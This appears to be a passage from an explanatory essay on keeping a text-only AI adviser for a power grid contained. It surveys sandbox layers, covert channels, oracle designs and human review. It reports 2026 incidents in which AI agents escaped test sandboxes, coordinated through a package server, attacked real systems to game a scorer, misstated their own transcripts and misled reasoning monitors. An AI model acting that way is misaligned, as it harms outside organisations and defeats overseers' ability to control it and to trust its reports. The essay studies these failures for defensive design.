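A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving any differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's figures on how often the suspicion affects what a model does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state, and found that awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, so readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

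Models can also mistake the real world for a simulation. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that nothing around it is real.

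Sometimes the testers cause the confusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

The grid company could avoid some of these problems by testing its adviser on old discs. These contain real readings, including the meter errors and gaps that a simulation might get wrong, and the company already knows what happened next. If the company also resets the adviser after every slip, the adviser can't compare one disc with another. But an old disc can test only the first recommendation, because it doesn't show how the grid would have responded to different switching. The company would still need a simulation for that.

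### What the grid adviser needs to know

| Information | Does the adviser need it? | Who could withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network layout, line ratings, readings and switching rules | Yes | The company, but the advice would be useless |
| Where repair crews are working | Yes, without their names | The company can leave out the names |
| Which customers most need power | Yes, at least as a ranking | The company can leave out the reasons |
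| Operators' names, shifts and past decisions | No | The company |
| The cabinet's configuration and alarm settings | No | The company |
| Published hardware manuals and computer security | No | The developer, in part |
| Persuasion | No, but some comes with fluent language | Probably nobody completely |

The adviser has to know that a crew is working on a dead line, because closing the wrong breaker could kill them, but it doesn't have to know who they are. To choose between cutting power to a warehouse and to a hospital, it needs some information about what people value, which the company can supply as a priority from 1 to 5 for each customer. But an adviser with only these numbers can't notice when one is out of date, such as when a school with a low priority has become a shelter during a heatwave.

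The operators may also have a social question, such as how many households would use less electricity this evening if the company asked them to. They could use a simple statistical program to estimate the answer from earlier appeals, instead of asking the adviser, and put the figure on the disc.

The adviser can infer some facts from the readings even if the company withholds them. Demand rises in the morning and often peaks in the evening, so the adviser can estimate the time of day without timestamps. It may then guess when the night shift is on duty. The company could blur the readings enough to prevent this, but that would also hide which lines were close to overloading.

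## Cutting every interface except text, and how isolation has held up

Whatever the adviser knows or guesses about the control room, it can use that knowledge only through the connections its cabinet has to other things. Engineers have several ways to limit or remove those connections, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Layer | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The operating system limits which files, programs and devices the AI's software may use | Flaws in the operating system, which the AI's software shares with everything else on the machine |
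| Virtual machine | The AI's software runs on a simulated computer with its own operating system | Flaws in the program that runs the simulation, and any network it provides |
| Network filtering | A gateway passes traffic only to approved destinations | Flaws in the gateway, and anything the approved destinations can reach |
| Air gap | No cable or radio link joins the computer to any other | Discs, maintenance staff and covert channels such as heat or noise |
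| No machinery | The computer controls nothing that can move or switch anything | The text, and whoever acts on it |

A sandbox is a software environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. A common kind is the Linux container, which is much narrower than the container Babcock and his co-authors described. All the Linux containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. For this reason, iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain". For *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in sandboxes of this kind and told models to escape. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) succeeded in 49 percent of attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026)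 scored too high for the test to measure further progress.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel is still inside the simulated computer. Engineers often also put a network filter around the virtual machine. How well the filter works depends on which destinations it approves, because an approved server may have connections of its own.

An air gap is the physical absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. The grid company has to do more than unplug a cable to create one, because many circuit boards come with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips. People also carry data across the gap. Most analysts think the Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached the control computers of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant on USB drives. The adviser's discs could bring in malicious software in the same way. A disc that went back to an office computer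 could also carry data out, but the company can prevent this by fitting a drive that can read discs but not write to them.

The 2012 oracle paper favors simple, inert barriers over clever ones. A gateway that filters messages has to process them, and a capable system could exploit any flaw in how it does so. The gateway also needs passwords, settings and updates, and a mistake in any of these can open it. An air gap processes nothing, and a technician can check it by looking for cables. However, it blocks useful messages as well as harmful ones.

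### The evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software, so OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. But it could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could download them from the internet.

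The package server was the weak part. It did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could leave messages on it for one another. Agents also used flaws in the server that OpenAI did not know about to reach the internet.

This had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training the model that later led the attack. Agents left a first message on the server on 12 May and were online by 26 May. Around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later response didn't know how significant the messages were. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged another run, but OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. The run continued until heavy traffic from the agents brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were online again the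 next day.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began to stop the tests only after its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Agents had internet access on and off over a period of 54 days, the last 11 of them after OpenAI had made its repairs.

The agents ran code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

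Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some agents declined to take part, but a barrier has to stop the agents that are willing to attack.

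Many of the agents were supposed to exploit a software flaw that could not be exploited. They had worked out the secret string that counted as an answer, but they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that OpenAI's first disclosure had described an attempt to steal the answers. On either account, the agents broke out to get a better score, much like the system in the Super Mario thought experiment. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained the string.

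OpenAI also found that the longer an agent was allowed to work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. It had given some agents far more reasoning time than its products allow. A cap on running time might have prevented part of the incident, though it would not have fixed the server.

The agents also tried to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated misstated in places which command an agent had run. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Angulo and colleagues argue that the boundary needs separate monitoring, because a transcript from a system that has broken out can't establish that the boundary held.

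OpenAI has since required high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster. It also removed the package server from that research environment. Automatic monitors must now read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models are trained or tested with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It made that estimate in hindsight, and in June people received an alert but let the run continue.

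Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused two weeks of training on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

In another pause in September, OpenAI stopped further training runs of its latest internal model after catching an agent in contact with a remote chatbot, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). The route was again a supporting network service. This happened about a month after OpenAI published its new controls, which suggests that finding every such route is difficult even for a company looking for them.

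Green criticizes OpenAI's handling of the earlier incident. A team saw the messages in May, but nobody acted. In July the company rebuilt the package server without fixing an operating system weakness that had been public for weeks. He thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites. The delays he describes were failures of supervision. A stronger sandbox would not have corrected them, but it might have made them matter less.

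### Anthropic's connected test machines

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the four break-ins by supposedly offline Claude models mentioned earlier. These three incidents involved six runs, in test environments supplied by a partner company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments connected to the internet, so the models did not have to defeat a barrier to get online.

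The mistake went unnoticed for months. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, but the earliest dated from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Each of the seven runs in the four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching the network would have had time to intervene.

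In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

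The first search found a model breaking into a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This is not the rate at which isolation fails. It excludes runs in which a model went online and did no harm, and it can't be used to judge how a properly sealed environment would have performed.

Anthropic stopped all its security tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since made its test environments more secure, introduced monitors that can block an action as it happens, and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

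The review also found that one kind of monitor Anthropic tested, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the malicious package. Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned that everything around it was simulated, and this misled the monitor into treating the attack as harmless. An inert barrier can't fail this way, because it doesn't interpret what the system writes.

Two other incidents from 2026 are evidence of how the models behave online, not of isolation failing, because both models had internet access. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 that access for the July test in which it tried to attack real people, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI describes unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in tests at the same institute, where that model also had open internet access.

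### How much of this applies to the grid adviser

Angulo and colleagues caution that the Hugging Face incident was a single event, with safeguards deliberately relaxed, and doesn't show how often such incidents occur. It also involved a very different system from the adviser. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were agents that could run commands on a computer, and each computer had some route to a network, whether by design or by mistake. The adviser can't run commands, and a separate program sends its text to a printer.

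To take over its own cabinet, the adviser would have to produce text that exploited a flaw in that program or in the printer. There is some risk of this, and OpenAI now also isolates software more strictly if a model could compromise it through its outputs. But a program that only prints plain characters offers few opportunities for attack, and even if the adviser took over the cabinet, it would have no network to use.

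The incidents are therefore strong evidence against trusting an ordinary software sandbox, on its own, to hold a capable agent. They are much weaker evidence about air gaps, because none of the models involved was behind one.

A control-room technician might break the isolation by plugging in a modem so that the supplier could maintain the cabinet remotely, and the operators might not realize for months. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, compares the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and concludes that the test environment is itself part of the security boundary. He recommends listing every tool, password and route out before a run, testing those routes, keeping network records and deciding in advance who may stop the run. Before anyone loads the weights, the grid company could open the cabinet, check it for cables and radio chips, and try to reach an office computer from it.

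Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a way to judge what such checks establish. They describe a sandbox as eight components:

- the system under test
- its environment
- the boundary
- the inputs that people control
- the monitors
- the means of intervening
- the evidence that people keep
- the residual risk, which is whatever can still get past the controls

A claim about the sandbox can then be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Suppose the company has photographs of the empty network card slot but no record of where the technician's laptop has been. It can show that the cabinet has no network card, but not that nothing harmful came in with the last set of weights, which the technician loaded from that laptop.

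### Proving that the enclosure is sound

Testing can find flaws in an enclosure but can't show that none remain. Formal verification tries to show this with a mathematical proof about the enclosure's code. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) proposes using it for AI sandboxes. The proposal followed an exercise, reported in April 2026, in which Anthropic told a Claude Mythos model to try to escape from a sandbox. The model succeeded. It then emailed a researcher and posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

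Blain's tool looks for errors in a program's arithmetic. For example, a program may need to reserve memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each. If it stores the total as a 32-bit number, any total above 2³² − 1 wraps around to start again from zero. With *n* = 2²⁸ + 1, the true total is 2³² + 16 bytes, but the program calculates 16. It therefore reserves 16 bytes for more than 268 million items, and whatever it writes after the first item goes into memory meant for something else.

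The tool turns this into a set of logical conditions and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them. The solver either returns a value of *n* that causes the error or proves that there isn't one. If the programmer adds a check that *n* is at most 2²⁸ − 1, the total can't exceed 2³² − 16, and the solver confirms that the error is impossible. Blain reports finding arithmetic flaws in four widely used pieces of software, including NASA flight software and an encryption library whose developers accepted a fix.

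The tool can find real errors, but the results don't show that it would have stopped the escape. Anthropic has not said publicly what kind of flaw was involved, so Blain, who works for a company that develops the tool, has to assume that it was arithmetic. The proofs also cover simplified extracts of code rather than whole programs. Many of the flaws that OpenAI found in its package server involved permissions and request handling, not arithmetic. No proof about code would have revealed that Anthropic's test machines were online.

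More complete proofs exist for a few small systems. In 2009, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, announced a proof that its code matches its specification. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. The Linux kernel, which ordinary containers depend on, has tens of millions of lines, and nobody has a comparable proof for it.

Verification is more practical for the adviser than for a research cluster because much less code has to be correct. The program between the model and the printer might need only a few hundred lines. The company could try to prove that the program accepts only letters, digits and ordinary punctuation, never writes outside its own memory, and stops after one page.

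## What a text-only channel can carry

A printer program that works perfectly still passes on whatever the adviser writes, and the cabinet may leak other information. Computer scientists studied both routes long before anyone applied that work to AI. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can tell from wrong outputs that the program does its job badly, but usually has no sign that it has leaked data.

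Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. His example is the bill for the service, since the owner gets a copy.
- Covert channels are routes that nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the speed of the rest of the computer.

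Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* lists power consumption as another covert channel. It also describes timing channels, in which the information lies in when something happens. The adviser's cabinet has a timing channel if the adviser can influence how long a slip takes to appear. This is a remote danger for a machine in a locked room, because somebody outside would have to be watching for the signal and know how to read it. But Lampson pointed out that any effect greater than zero, however small, can carry a message reliably if the sender encodes it suitably. The message just takes longer to send when the effect is smaller.

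Lampson's first remedy is that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next, much like the reset after every slip. Next, any other program it calls must be either trustworthy or confined as well, and OpenAI's package server was neither. Finally, the customer should fix in advance everything that goes into the remaining channels. For example, the grid company could release each slip exactly two minutes after the question and have the processors do dummy work until then. Lampson warned that this could be expensive. A customer who can accept some leakage could instead limit how much information the covert channels carry.

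In Lampson's confinement problem, the customer is entitled to the program's output and worries that the program will leak data to outsiders. In AI containment, the system may manipulate the person who reads its output, so the legitimate channel matters most. The operators can't fix the contents of a message in advance, because then they wouldn't need the system, but they can limit the message's size.

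### Counting the bits

Output bandwidth is the amount of information, measured in bits, that a system can send out in a given time or in one answer. A choice among *N* possible messages carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so an answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A thousand such answers carry at most about 1,585 bits.

Ordinary prose carries much less information per character than its alphabet would allow, because readers can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people make such guesses and arrived at roughly 1 bit per character. Language models give similar results. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*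 (2026), which uses a different method and an alphabet of only 26 letters and a space, gives 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for prose by GPT-5.

The figure also depends on how much text precedes each character. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found that models' estimates were within Shannon's bounds after 100 characters of context but kept falling slowly until about 10,000. One bit per character is therefore a reasonable round number for a page.

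| Output | Information it can carry |
|---|---|
| One answer of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 1.58 bits |
| A slip naming one breaker to open and two to close, out of 400, with a load forecast from 0 to 127 percent | About 32 bits |
| A thousand answers of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | About 1,585 bits |
| A page of 3,000 characters in ordinary English | About 3,000 bits |
| A page of 3,000 characters drawn freely from an alphabet of 93 | About 19,600 bits |
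| The weights of a 4-gigabyte model | 32 billion bits |

The two figures for a page differ because the lower one assumes that the text reads like normal prose. A reviewer who rejects strings of random symbols limits the system to about 3,000 bits per page. The real limit is probably somewhat higher, because most people would accept slightly odd wording.

These numbers rule out an escape in which the adviser prints its own weights. At fifty full pages of English a day, it would need almost 600 years to spell them out, and somebody would have to type them in. But a password or a short set of instructions fits easily on one page.

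### Why a narrow channel slows manipulation

Persuading someone usually takes words. A system that can print a page can give reasons, flatter the reader, tell a story and answer objections before anyone raises them. The adviser can do none of this in a single 32-bit slip with a fixed format. Fifty slips a day carry about 1,600 bits, roughly half a page of English, and the operators can keep and compare them all.

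Bits measure how many alternatives a message selects among, not how much depends on the choice. Suppose an operator at a power company asks an AI adviser whether it is safe to close a breaker while a repair crew is working on the line behind it. A false "yes" carries less than two bits and could kill the crew. The adviser could also influence the company over months, without printing a sentence, by recommending slightly worse switching whenever a particular substation was involved.

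Someone can extract a 1,000-bit program from a system that only answers "yes" or "no" by asking whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on. This would have to be deliberate, but it shows that limiting the length of each answer is not enough without also limiting the number of answers.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

A different approach is to change what the system is rewarded for, so that it has no reason to manipulate anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. In their deliberately pessimistic model, an oracle chooses whichever output will earn it the most reward. At least one possible output would eventually lead people to release it, and release earns the highest reward of all. Any sufficiently intelligent oracle therefore chooses that output, even if its box has no other flaw.

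Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. If the grid adviser worked this way, a forecast of tomorrow's peak load on a line would go through these steps:

1. The adviser writes its forecast to a sealed store, and a separate program draws a random number.
2. In 49 cases out of 50, the program shuts the adviser down with no reward. Only then do the operators read the forecast.
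3. In the remaining case, nobody ever reads it. An automatic scorer waits for tomorrow's meter reading and rewards the adviser according to how close it came.

The adviser doesn't know in advance whether people will read its answer. The answer can earn reward only if nobody reads it, so the adviser does best by answering as if nobody will, in which case a manipulative answer would achieve nothing.

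The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *I* is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value and *o* is the answer. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means its average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of *F*. A common choice is −(*F* − *o*)². If the load is equally likely to reach 90 or 100 percent, a forecast of 95 scores −25 on average, while a forecast of 90 scores −50.

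Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the predictions, the companies made between 0 and 25. When people read a prediction, it partly fulfilled itself, and the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network learned only from the unread predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the ones people read. For example, it predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, but when people read that prediction, the company made 7.8.

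That error is the drawback of removing the motive. A network rewarded for predictions that people read could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and been exactly right, because 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. It would have been more accurate because its prediction changed the outcome to match.

For some questions the counterfactual answer is the more useful one. Operators who want warning of an overload need to know what will happen if they do nothing. Recommendations are much harder, because scoring an unread one would require somebody or something to carry it out, switching breakers on advice that no person has seen. The operators could instead choose the switching themselves and ask only for a forecast of the result, but they would have to go ahead with the switching in the unread cases too, without the forecast.

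They also mustn't ask a second adviser when a forecast is missing. The first adviser could anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The same problem arises if a neighbouring grid company runs its own oracle and draws its own random numbers, because each oracle would then learn from days when people had read the other's forecasts.

### Whether the scorer is safe

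Even if no person reads an oracle's answer, an automatic scorer still processes it. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, originally thought that a scorer would be secure if it only measured the distance between two numbers. The researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical system that the oracle's predictions might affect. Simply making the scorer hard to hack would bring back the original problem with boxing, which is that the system is looking for ways around its barriers.

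Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that ordinary training wouldn't favour attacks on the scorer. The risk depends on which goal the training produces. One possible system tries to make its answer match the true value, while another tries to make the scorer record a match. They behave identically until the second gets a chance to cheat, so people can't tell them apart by their results alone. Wei Dai then noticed that even the first might try to change the true value, for instance by tampering with the grid so that the load matched its forecast. The design seems to need a system that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it does, which Wei Dai called a "rather unnatural kind of agent".

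*underspecification of oracle ai* similarly argues that an oracle that ignored all the consequences of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but that it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to make training produce one reliably. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that their reward gives no motive for manipulation if the scorer is secure, but they don't show that a trained system will care only about that reward. Wei Dai thinks their description of the design as "both safe and useful" is wrong or misleading, and he seems right on this point.

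The grid company doesn't train its adviser, so hiding one slip in fifty would not change the model's goals, if it has any, unless the company retrained it on the results. Wei Dai notes that a system that keeps learning may also perform very badly while it adjusts to new conditions.

### Choosing from a short list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer, but the AI can choose only from a list of answers they believe to be safe. Engineers at the grid company could check eight switching plans in advance and have the adviser pick one by printing a number from 1 to 8. Each answer would then carry at most 3 bits of information.

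An oracle's reward can depend on what happens after it answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle asked to pick the company whose shares will do best over the next week. If the list has *n* companies and its choice finishes in place *r*, it earns (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1), so first place earns 1 and last place earns 0. The oracle can still change the result because people see its answer. A prediction that a share will rise may persuade investors to buy it.

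The best questions are therefore those where giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The grid question mostly passes this test, because printing "6" doesn't make plan 6 any better at relieving a line. The company would still have trouble scoring the choice, since it can carry out only one plan on a given evening. For the similar problem of choosing among research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then comparing the two. The power company would instead have to simulate the plans it didn't use.

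The safety argument assumes that every answer on the list is safe and that the oracle optimizes only the reward for its present answer. Without the second assumption, it could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Several oracles could also produce such a series between them. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't check and reward the first half before they see the second, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message.

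Under those assumptions, the design is the most practical of the three for a control room, and the company could impose the list on any model. But the adviser could never suggest a plan outside the eight on the list, so it would be no help on a night when none of them is any good.

### Ending the reward before the door opens

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design called BoMAI, which lets the system write freely but keeps its human operator in a sealed room with the computer. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the system receives no reward for any remaining steps. The system is "myopic", meaning it chooses outputs only to maximise reward in the current episode.

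The system can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all the episode's rewards are settled. Any power the system gained outside would therefore come too late to affect those rewards. Cohen and colleagues include the operator to reward tasks that a program can't judge, not to catch bad outputs, and they write that "having a human in the loop is not a safety measure".

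The rewards are stored in a computer's memory, and the system's model of the world might treat the stored number itself as the reward. The system could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the number. Past experience can't refute this model if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

Cohen and colleagues have the system favour theories of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a theory's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a theory that needs ten more units starts with 1/1,024 of the weight it would otherwise have. They assume that a sufficiently accurate theory needs more memory if it tracks both the room and the outside world. If so, a strong enough penalty should eventually leave the system with a theory in which outside events can't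 affect the system's present reward.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. They also prove that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onwards the system has no incentive to influence the outside world. The proof doesn't establish when that episode will come, and a system could do harm before then. They offer only informal reasons to expect that it wouldn't. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. In ten simulated control tasks, they found that successful programs for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks, a result they present as preliminary.

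Nobody could run the system as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The room could be built, though its design is extreme. It is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio waves. If the pressure between the layers rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole structure, including the operator. Cohen and colleagues think the operator's job would still be much safer than coal mining.

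The design also rewards the system for convincing the operator, which is the wrong goal for many purposes. The operator must score an answer before anyone can try it outside, so correctness helps only as far as the operator can recognise it. Suppose a control-room operator in the sealed room asked whether anybody needed to go to a substation at once. A truthful "yes" would make the operator leave the room and end the reward, so the system would earn more by answering "no".

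*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes two variants to encourage correct answers. One puts two systems in the room to argue opposite sides, and both lose if the door opens early. The other scores a system by how well its text helps the operator predict events. If an event happens, the system scores better if the operator gave it a 90 percent chance than if the operator gave it 50 percent. Neither variant would help with an overloaded line, since the operator can't switch anything from inside the room.

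### When text becomes a command

All three designs assume that a person, or at most a simple scorer, receives the text. Suppose the grid adviser produces this line:

`OPEN 214; CLOSE 305, 306`

Suppose an AI system writes an instruction to switch three circuit breakers on a power grid. If the instruction is printed on paper, an operator can check the board, see that a crew is working behind breaker 306, and leave the grid unchanged. If a program sends the same line to the switching system, all three breakers may move before anyone has looked at the board. A computer's command line will carry out any text it recognises as a command, and another AI system might treat the line as a request and use its own tools to fulfil it. The characters and the number of bits are the same in every case. Text output is harmless only while a person is the one who reads it and really decides what to do. An operator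 who carries out every instruction unread provides no more protection than a direct connection to the switching system.

A company's system can therefore stop being text-only even if nobody touches the cabinet. Suppose the office scans the slips for its records, and an AI agent with access to email summarises them each morning. The adviser now has a possible route to email, because a sentence on a slip could influence what the agent does. Lampson's rule about other programs applies in the opposite direction, so any program that reads the slips must be confined, or the company must have good reason to trust it with whatever they contain.

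A fixed format leaves little room for persuasion, but it makes this harder to guard against because it is the easiest kind of output for a program to read. The company could keep programs from operating the breakers by using a switching console that has no data input and responds only to hand-operated switches. But then the company couldn't automate any switching that has to happen faster than a person can do it by hand.

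## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

If the operators do all the switching by hand, the adviser can cause harm only through advice that they follow. But an operator can read every word of a slip without really reviewing it. A real review has four conditions:

- The operator understands what the slip recommends and what would follow from it.
- The operator can check it against something that the adviser did not supply.
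- The operator has time to do so.
- The operator is free to refuse.

A "human in the loop" is a person who approves each action of an automated system. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some organisations include such a person only as a formality, in a system that leaves no room for the person's judgment. They think a human in the loop can work, but only if the designers plan for it and can explain why it should work.

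Manheim and Homewood also write that a supervisor generally needs to understand, among other things, a system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact and how it responds to change. Nobody understands a current AI model that well. The operator's task is easier because the slip is about the grid, and someone who knows the grid can often judge a switching plan without knowing how the adviser found it. Judging the plans gets harder as the adviser improves. For example, opening a second line can sometimes relieve an overloaded one, but a plan to do this looks wrong to anyone who hasn't worked through the power flows. An operator who approves such a plan because the last twenty odd-looking ones worked is relying on the adviser's record.

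Permission alone does not make an operator free to refuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. In the control room, the operator reads the board, decides what to do and works the console. Refusing a slip is a decision, but it leaves the line at 104 percent of its rated load. An operator who has no other way to relieve the line will be tempted to accept whatever comes out of the printer. The temptation grows if managers ask operators to explain every refusal but never an approval.

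### Answers that are cheap to check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works, regardless of who found the answer or what they wanted.

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, regard computer algebra systems, which solve equations and integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. To make their answers easier to verify, they want to connect these systems to interactive theorem provers, programs in which every step of a proof follows from fixed axioms so that the computer can check it. Writing such a proof is often harder than ordinary rigorous mathematics, but if an AI system writes it, the reviewer avoids most of that work. Sarma and Hay worry that a larger AI system could otherwise exploit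 flaws in a mathematical component to give answers that are hard to verify, and so carry out a complicated plan without the user noticing.

A verified proof establishes only the theorem as stated. Suppose the adviser proves that a plan keeps every line below 95 percent, given the readings on the disc. The proof would still be valid if one of the meters were broken. A person still has to read the theorem and its assumptions, but these may take up only half a page, even if the proof takes up a thousand.

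Most of the adviser's answers can't come with a proof, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Answer | How a reviewer can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in a formal language | Run a proof checker | The theorem may not be the one people needed |
| A forecast that a plan will bring a line down to 91 percent | Run a separate power-flow program on the same readings | Faulty readings, or an error in both programs' model of the network |
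| A new setting for the office software | Try it on a copy and keep the old setting | Damage that appears after the old setting is gone |
| A statement that no crew is working behind a breaker | Telephone the crews | A crew that nobody has on the list |
| A plan for which lines to build over twenty years | Compare it with other forecasts, then build | Most of what matters |

If the effects of a change are easy to reverse, people can test it by making it. An operator can usually close a breaker again within seconds, so a mistaken recommendation to open one may do very little harm. But closing a breaker onto a line where people are working can kill them, and reopening it can't undo that. Whether a breaker is safe to experiment with can therefore change within a day, as crews start or finish work on the line.

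The company could ask the adviser only questions whose answers are easy to check. This would be one of the most effective things it could do, because the adviser's motives would then hardly matter. But people can't easily check a twenty-year building plan, and they may want help most with plans like that.

### The AI-box role-plays

A system that can talk its reviewer out of checking may not need a convincing answer. Since 2002 people have explored this in a role-play called the AI-box experiment. One person plays an AI in a box and another plays a gatekeeper who can let it out, and they type messages to each other. Yudkowsky devised it as a reply to people who couldn't imagine anything that even a vastly more intelligent AI could say to make them open the box. His main rules are:

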